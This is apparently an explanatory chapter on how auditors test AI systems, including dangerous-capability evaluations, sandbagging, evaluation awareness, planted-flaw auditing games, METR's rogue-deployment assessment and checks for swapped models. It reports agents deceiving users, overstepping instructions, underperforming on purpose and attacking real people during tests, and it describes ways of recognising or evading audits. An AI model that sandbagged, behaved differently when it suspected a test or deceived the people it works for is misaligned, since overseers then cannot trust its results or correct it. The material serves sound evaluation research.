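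The most direct remedy is to test the system on the job. The hospital could run the sorting software for three months alongside the clerks who sort the letters, without acting on its answers. Clinicians would grade the letters on which the software and the clerks disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, since both can be wrong about the same letter. That would give the auditor a miss rate for this hospital's patients and letters, with the clerks as a comparison. The trial would not show how staff behave once they rely on the software, which the hospital can learn only after the software goes live.

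## Testing for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour

Running the sorting software alongside the clerks for three months would show the hospital how the software usually performs, but would reveal little about the worst it could do. Suppose the maker offers an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model, that reads the letters, books the appointments and emails the clinics. An intruder might be able to use the agent to break into the hospital's network. The agent might also do something that neither the hospital nor the maker wants, which researchers call misaligned behaviour, such as clearing a backlog by marking letters as booked when they are not.

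Auditors measure accuracy on a typical sample of inputs, but when they test for safety they look for the worst case. Finding dangerous behaviour is much stronger evidence than failing to find it. If an AI agent breaks into a test network once, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the auditor may have written poor prompts, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. If the agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, an auditor who lets it try once will probably record a failure, while an intruder who lets it try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

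### From a threat model to a conclusion

A safety test starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. For the hospital, the threat might be a criminal with little technical skill who uses the agent to get from a clinic's email account to the patient records. Testers won't test for threats that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's own models, and one of its eight claims about misalignment is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. An auditor should check that claim too, by looking for routes to harm that the company left out.

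The auditor then picks tasks that stand in for the steps in the threat model. For break-ins, these are often "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. These puzzles are a rough substitute for a hospital network because they are known to have a solution, which makes them easier, and no security staff are watching.

Elicitation means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. The easiest methods are better prompts, more tools and more attempts. Training the model further on examples of the task takes more work. The auditor should use at least the methods available to the person in the threat model. A thief who has copied the model's weights could retrain it, for example, which a criminal with only a chat window couldn't do.

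Next, the auditor compares the result with a threshold. Companies' safety plans often require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, so the comparison can determine how a company releases the model. A result just under the threshold is weak reassurance. If the threshold is solving half the puzzles, and the model solves 45% after two weeks of elicitation, another two weeks might push it past the threshold. Companies also revise their thresholds, so an auditor should state which version applies. In its August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

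Finally, the auditor should list what the team did not try, such as methods it had no time for, tools it withheld and versions of the model it never saw. Without this list, readers can't tell whether a model withstood thorough testing or was tested only briefly. SecureBio, for example, tested Astra for four days.

Strong elicitation can also be dangerous. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that it gave agents internet access in cybersecurity tests because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people unconnected to the task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like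 a real attack, so this restriction belongs on the list too.

### Sandbagging

Capability tests assume that the model is doing its best, but a model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could arise. A dishonest developer could train a model to look harmless. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability might only hide it, and training a model to stop refusing requests might leave it quietly underperforming instead. A model could also underperform for reasons of its own. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

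In December 2025, AISI had evidence that models can sandbag (deliberately underperform) when prompted to, but none that they do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Since then, OpenAI has disclosed that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capability tasks. In November 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called this concerning but unlikely to come from ambitious goals. The disclosure undermines the assumption that a model tries equally hard at every task, but it isn't evidence that Astra hides dangerous abilities, because it concerns safety work and not tests of those abilities.

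### Evaluation awareness

A model can only adjust its behaviour for a test if it can recognise one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The leading commercial models scored well above chance, and four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

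When judging whether transcripts of realistic office work were tests, GPT-5.4 relied more often on the nature of the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of a test. An auditor who removes words like "benchmark" from the instructions may therefore hide the test from one model but not another.

Judging a transcript is easier than noticing a test while working on it, so figures from a model's own test runs are more relevant. AISI published its newest findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

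Two other figures for Claude models are much lower because they measure different things. In one alignment evaluation, roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts included a statement that it might be in a test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

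*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's written reasoning changed its rate of covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, which suggests that test results may be too favourable. But because the effect varies so much, an auditor can't correct for it by adjusting scores by a fixed amount.

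### From the test to real use

Suppose the auditor tests the hospital's agent 1,000 times and never sees it misbehave, but in 960 of those runs it considers whether it is being tested. If this doesn't affect its behaviour, the 1,000 clean runs put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. If the agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the bound rises to about 7%. The auditor usually can't tell which case applies. Even the 40 runs may include some in which the agent suspected a test without writing it down. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

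*The Evaluation Differential* recommends narrowing the claim. The auditor can collect four kinds of evidence:

- whether the model behaves differently in tests and in conditions close to real use
- whether it says that it is in a test
- whether its internal activity shows that it recognises one
- whether changing the clues to a test changes its behaviour

The hospital's auditor could compare how the agent behaves on obviously invented letters and on copies of real letters with the names changed. This needs no access to the company's internal records. If the behaviour differs, the auditor should limit the conclusion to the conditions tested instead of giving the agent a general safety score.

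The opposite mistake is to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought that nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the AISI incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task. In simulated repeats, the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

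### Experiments with planted flaws

A safety test that finds no problems is convincing only if it would probably have caught a bad model. Anthropic relied on this kind of argument in April 2026 when it concluded that its Mythos Preview model had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. A critic at Redwood Research agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence for the assessment's reliability was often weak. One way to get better evidence is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

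In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high ratings from the automated scorer used in its training. The model had also learned to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. One of several useful techniques was a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The exercise also included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly reported one.

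Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, added models that did not sandbag to their sandbagging game. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, performing worse than they could on at least one test unless the input contained a secret signal. The other three did not, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The "blue team" of auditors, also three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that sandbagged and at 50% or less for each that did not.

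In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave all three innocent models a more than 90% chance of being sandbaggers, and the only model it confidently cleared was a sandbagger. The sandbagging models' wrong answers looked like those of an ordinary weaker model, so reading them revealed little, while the innocent models' odd habits made them look suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms, and the team did not trust them.

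In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct example of a test question was enough to bring out its full ability on that test. The team caught the sandbagger it had previously cleared, but the probability it gave to the other one being a sandbagger fell from 93% to 49%, and it finished with two of the five models judged correctly. It had no time to train any model on the security puzzles, the only test on which that other sandbagger held back. The researchers later found that this training would probably have exposed it.

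Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to settle that question, because the score after training is the better estimate either way. But the method requires a correct example, which may not exist for a dangerous task that nobody has completed. The game covered only tests with clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model.

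### What the AuditBench results show

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and the same team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents describing it, and the models were then trained not to confess by a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

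The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways of questioning the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a second model writing varied questions | 51.6–58.0% |
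| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three unusual methods were writing the first words of the model's answer, having the model continue plain text, and having it write the user's next message. They helped only when a second model varied the questions, because the agent rarely used them well on its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

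Extra tools could also mislead the agent. With the honesty tool applied, models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those claims. The agent also sometimes failed to follow up good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

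The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

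These figures are generous because they allow ten guesses. A report that names ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would be of little use to the hospital. But Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the models an auditor could use in December 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

Detection rates like these determine how far a clean result should lower the estimated chance of a flaw. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden flaw, and the auditor's method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 35.5% of flaws, a clean result lowers that chance only to just under 7%. With the best AuditBench tool, which catches 58%, it falls to about 4.5%. To get below 1%, the method would have to catch about 91% of flaws.

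### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

These calculations assume that an auditor would find a natural flaw as easily as a planted one, but planted flaws may be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of training on a single subject, which leaves traces inside the model that auditing tools can detect. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model. Auditors in these experiments also know there is a flaw to find.

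Some planted flaws may be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that chose on its own to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt when auditors try to bring out its abilities.

Three papers from 2026 make it difficult to settle this in either direction:

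- *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of tools for reading a model's internals varies enormously with how the researchers planted the flaw.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones.
- *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests checking how natural a planted-flaw model's internal activity and written reasoning look before using it to judge tools.

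An auditor who cites a success rate from an experiment with planted flaws should say how the researchers planted them. The most useful figure is probably the lowest success rate across several kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind is closest to the training of the next commercial model.

### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need white-box access to a model so that they can attack it more effectively, interpret its workings and train it further. They argued that auditors also need documents about how the company built and deployed the model.

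The newer experiments support the case for further training more strongly than the rest of this argument. In the sandbagging game, prompts did not reliably bring out the models' hidden abilities, while one training example did. An auditor doesn't always need to see the weights for this, because a company can let outsiders train a model through its own interface.

The evidence for white-box tools, which read a model's internals, is weaker. In AuditBench, among models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Some white-box tools did make a large difference in some cases. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary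 chat exposed the behaviour in one run out of 16, a sparse autoencoder in eight, and an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, in 14. Two black-box tools did slightly better, exposing it in 15.

Those black-box tools require the auditor to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, and many companies' public products don't allow either. An audit contract that guarantees only "black-box access" could therefore exclude the methods that worked best.

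Probes have the same problem outside the sandbagging game. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research showing that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across different kinds of deception, so a probe that detects deliberately planted lies may miss lies that arise naturally.

White-box tools are most useful for detecting what questioning a model cannot reveal. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 covers awareness that the model never wrote down, which no one could have measured by reading transcripts. However, there is no independent check on how often white-box readings are wrong. For now, an auditor should treat a white-box finding as a lead and look for behaviour that confirms it, and should not treat a reading that finds no problem as evidence that a model is safe.

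### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR combined most of these methods in the most ambitious outside assessment so far, examining the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployments", groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

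The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose. METR assessed companies, not individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, not only when a new model comes out.

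The threat model has three parts: whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, the motive, and the opportunity, given the companies' safeguards. Opportunity depends on monitoring inside the companies. To assess the means, METR combined six benchmarks, four of them its own, with eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to imitate sunlight. It also used information from the companies and public reports of what agents had done in practice.

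METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the results as uneven. Where progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

To assess motive, METR relied mainly on incidents and put little weight on tests of a model's tendencies or on staged demonstrations. It collected cases from company publications, private company reports and its own tests. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, counts 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in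 which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

Relying on incidents partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because some incidents happened during real work. But METR could only count those that someone noticed and, in the companies' case, chose to report. Finding no attempts to gain power is therefore weaker evidence than finding many attempts to cheat, especially because an agent would have reason to hide an attempt to gain power.

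METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or made one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. The first claim is well supported, since the agents had shown both the skills and the willingness to overstep. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what agents can't do. METR based it on the agents' poor performance at stealth and strategy, but a model would also have performed poorly if it was sandbagging or if METR had not pushed it hard enough. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, which makes undetected sandbagging less likely because the evaluators had a chance to see a model planning to hold back.

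METR also described how its arrangement with the companies limited the report. A company could withdraw without public disclosure at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. If one had withdrawn because its results were bad, readers would have seen a report on fewer companies, with no explanation. Companies could also remove or anonymise their confidential information. METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some details that supported its main points were removed without any note.

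METR says that its need for good relations with the companies also affected the report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could not learn from the report whose agents were safer. But the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an important concession to METR. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

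The reassuring part of the conclusion was also meant to be temporary. METR expected agents to be able to run much more robust rogue deployments within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A reader in December should not use the spring report as evidence about the models in use then.

The same evaluator may also have much less access the next time. In October 2026, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess only the argument that Anthropic had written down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed.

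## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

Auditors can reach a sound conclusion about one system while the public uses another. A company might cheat by showing the auditor a better system than its customers get. It might cut costs by sending some customers' requests to a cheaper model. Or it might update its product after the audit, as most software companies regularly do.

In the best-known case from another industry, Volkswagen's emissions software behaved differently when it recognised the official test. Researchers helped expose this by measuring cars' exhaust emissions on the road.

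A swap is easier to hide in an AI service, because the model runs on the provider's computers and customers see only its answers. If the maker of the hospital's software rents a language model through a reseller, it may not know which model is answering either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check that compared their answers with the official model's. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% when bought through the resellers. These resellers serve customers who can't or won't buy from the official source, so the figures are weak evidence about established providers.

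### Statistical tests for a swapped model

The simplest test uses a marker question, which the audited model and a cheaper one answer correctly at different rates. Suppose the audited model gets it right 80% of the time and the cheaper one 50%. The auditor asks the live system the question n times and compares its success rate with 80%. Under the normal approximation, the number of queries needed is:

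n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is 0.8 and p₁ is the success rate if there has been a swap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a swap. If the provider has replaced the model completely, p₁ is 0.5 and 17 queries are enough. If it sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, p₁ is 0.77 and the auditor needs about 1,440, because the gap between p₀ and p₁ is ten times smaller and the number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Asking one question 1,440 times would stand out in a system that receives about 200 letters a week.

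A better marker is an answer that the audited model almost never gives. Suppose the audited model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts, while the cheaper model gives it half the time. If the auditor reports a swap at the first such answer, 32 queries catch a swap that sends one query in ten to the cheaper model about 81% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm.

Published tests use ordinary text instead of a single marker. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that collects answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures whether they differ more between the two sources than within each. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It detected nearly all replacements by an entirely different model, but only about three-quarters of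 those within Meta's Llama family. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models differed from the versions Meta published. Each check cost less than $1.

A difference doesn't prove that a provider is dishonest, because honest providers run the same model with different settings. They may add hidden instructions, penalise repetition or change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by adjusting for one overall temperature and then counting the answers that would still be very surprising from the advertised model. In tests on 26 honest services, the method wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that one in ten answers came from a substitute model in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Two older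 tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, detected no swaps in the conditions where the researchers compared them.

The method of Mei and colleagues almost never detected a substitution in long answers when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, which companies with closed models don't provide.

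*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests a service without access to the model's weights by asking it for random numbers. Each model is biased in the numbers it chooses. The auditor first measures these biases in a trusted source of the model and in likely substitutes, then works out how many queries the test will need. Among pairs of models that the method could tell apart, it caught a 30% swap 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were offering the same model, because they compressed it or ran it differently. A flag can therefore help an auditor check whether the audited system has changed, but it is weak evidence of fraud.

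Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe ways to evade such tests. Programs that identify a model by its writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give a false one. A provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions can send only those to the genuine model.

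### When the company knows the questions

A 2025 Reuters investigation found that Meta had monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches and deleted the ads it found (described in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*). The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

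Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. Suppose the hospital's system misses 2% of urgent letters, so that it misses eight of the 400 in the auditor's test. If the maker knows which letters are in the test, its staff can read them and correct five answers. That leaves three misses, or 0.75%, and the claim of fewer than 1% appears to be true. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a balanced fairness audit of 400 cases, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of difference in how a model treats two groups.

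One proposal is to have the company record its system's answers to a much larger set of cases than the auditor will check. The auditor then retrieves a secret selection of those answers, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones were chosen. If the company had to answer 2,000 urgent letters in advance, its system would miss 40. The company would have to correct 33 of those misses to have a 95% chance of passing on a random 400.

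The auditor can include a few cases whose genuine answers it already knows, so that it can spot altered answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding the questions often roughly doubles the chance of catching manipulation this way. The chance was still very small in one data set where the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. These calculations use real data sets, but no company was trying to deceive an auditor.

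Secrecy during the audit doesn't stop a company from changing its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove how unfair the new model can be even if it gives the same answers on the audited cases. Suppose a lender's model approves half of 500 men and half of 500 women, and an auditor checks 100 of these applicants. The lender then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 people but may give different answers for the rest. The lender can open a gap of 80 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates, however well the auditor chose the 100. If the auditor checks 400, the lender can still open a gap of 20 points.

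The proof assumes a model flexible enough to treat every applicant separately. When the researchers tried ordinary models, the gaps were smaller than the proof allows, but larger audits didn't eliminate them. Repeating the original questions wouldn't expose such a lender, because the answers would be the same, so the auditor has to keep asking new questions.

The company also shouldn't choose the cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a company can assemble a sample that looks representative and passes, even though its full data would fail. It recommends that auditors draw their own large samples.

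The hospital has an advantage over most auditors because it handles its own letters. It can mix test letters in with the real ones, sent from ordinary clinics on ordinary days. It can also compare the answers the maker gives in the audit with its own log of what the live system did with the same letters.

### Hardware attestation

In a company attestation, the company signs a statement that the live system is the one the auditor tested. This makes the company easier to hold responsible if the statement is false, but the statement comes from the party the auditor is checking.

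Hardware attestation gets the statement from a chip instead. When a protected machine starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, so that someone elsewhere can verify what is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an audit to the service that customers use:

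1. A secure enclave, the sealed-off part of a chip described earlier, starts up and proves which software it is running.
2. The company sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score.
4. When customers use the service, another enclave checks the model's fingerprint against that record before loading it. It then signs each answer.

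The researchers built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Generating 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The prototype cost more mostly because it couldn't use graphics chips. On NVIDIA graphics chips with built-in protection, the overhead is below 7% for most language-model queries, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle.

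The design also lets a company test a compressed model and then serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. In the prototype's general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. An auditor who accepts the compressed model as a substitute is again judging a system that nobody tested.

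Attestation has other weaknesses:

- The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the method ties the provider to particular chips. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.
- Someone with physical access may be able to break it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a cheap, three-minute attack that defeated the latest protections from three chipmakers. The attacker has to insert a small device beside a memory chip and take control of the operating system. An outsider would find that hard, but a company under audit may own the machine.
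- A fingerprint is useful only if someone has reviewed the matching code and can rebuild it to get the same fingerprint. According to the blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta made this fully possible for its private AI service.
- Customers can check an attestation only if the provider lets them.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that locks in the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer for that input. If the auditor records the commitment during the audit, customers can check later answers against it.

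Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. One system takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens. Another can prove 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but only for very small models. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single chip, which would be a very large improvement. Xia and colleagues warn that these figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different hardware and security settings. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient complete system known to its authors takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

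These proof systems also prove the computation of a version of the model that uses simpler arithmetic. On long texts, the real model's output can diverge from that version's, and an honest company then can't produce a proof.

The hospital wouldn't need a proof for every letter. The maker could record all its answers, and the hospital could then pick 300 at random and ask for proofs of those. If the maker had used a different model for 1% of the letters, the hospital would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that had no proof.

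Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the model performs well. A proof for a system that misses 8% of urgent letters is as valid as one for a system that misses 0.2%. A proof also doesn't show that the scanning program read the letter correctly or that the booking screen displayed the model's answer. The auditor still has to test these separately.

### What should reopen an audit

Even if nobody cheats, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They suggest that auditors repeat deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and review major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes quickly, including the configuration drift described earlier.

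A new event rarely undoes every finding, so the hospital can often repeat just part of the audit.

| Event | Finding in doubt | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The maker replaces the model | Miss rate and reliability | Run the old and new versions on the same letters |
| The maker changes the cut-off score or a filter | Miss rate | Recount the misses from the scores already on file |
| The system gains a tool, such as permission to cancel appointments | Safety | Repeat the safety tests, but keep the miss rate |
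| The hospital adds a clinic or a new type of letter | Whether the test letters still resemble the real ones | Grade a sample from the new source |
| A missed letter seriously harms a patient | Any finding that the incident contradicts | Find the cause, then look for the same fault in other letters |

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when they no longer do. For the hospital, this might read:

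"This conclusion applies to version 4.1 with a cut-off score of 0.5, used on family doctors' letters at the hospital's six clinics. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the maker changes the model, the scanning program or the cut-off score, if the hospital adds a clinic, or if any stored test letter receives a different score."

The last condition matters most because the hospital can check it without the maker's help. If a finding lapses only when the maker announces a change, it stays in force after every unannounced change. Conditions can also be too strict. If correcting a spelling mistake on the booking screen cancels the whole audit, the hospital will soon start ignoring the expiry notices.

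### Monitoring between audits

Counting missed letters is a slow way to detect a change in the system. A system that misses 0.5% of the hospital's 1,000 urgent letters a year misses about one every ten weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, it would miss a little over one every two weeks, and the hospital might need a month or two to be sure that something had changed. The number of letters marked urgent each week is quicker to collect, but with about 19 urgent letters in a typical week, it could vary from 11 to 27 by chance.

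Rerunning stored letters is much faster. During the audit, the hospital can save 200 letters with their urgency scores, then send them through the system again every week. If a change moves 2% of letters to a different pile, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will move. Comparing scores can also reveal changes that don't move a letter, such as a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 within the urgent pile. This assumes that the software gives the same letter the same score each time, which the auditor should check at the start. If the software runs on the maker's servers, the hospital should also replace some of the letters regularly, in case the maker has stored the answers.

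For a chatbot, whose answers vary, the auditor can use the method of Gao and colleagues, which compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones and doesn't require the model's weights. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that passing such a check once doesn't show that a service will stay the same, so the auditor has to repeat the check.

Monitoring can detect that a system has changed, but usually not whether the change matters. It also misses problems that come from outside the system. Suppose a hospital uses software to pick out urgent referral letters, and monitors it by rerunning a stored set of letters. If family doctors adopt a new referral form that puts the diagnosis in a box the software ignores, the stored letters will score exactly as before, but the software will miss more urgent referrals. To catch this, staff have to keep reading some of the letters it marks as routine.

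### An update at the hospital

Suppose the maker announces version 4.2, with a new model and "improved accuracy". The audit of version 4.1 doesn't cover it, but the hospital can avoid starting again by running both versions on the 2,500 letters from the latest quarter, about 250 of them urgent, while still acting only on version 4.1's answers.

The two versions disagree on 60 letters. Clinicians grade those 60 and find that 12 are urgent. Version 4.2 put nine of the 12 in the routine pile, and version 4.1 put the other three there. The letters on which the versions agree can't affect the comparison, so version 4.2 missed exactly six more urgent letters than version 4.1 did. Its miss rate is at least nine in 250, or 3.6%. Grading the 60 letters is enough to show that the hospital should refuse the update.

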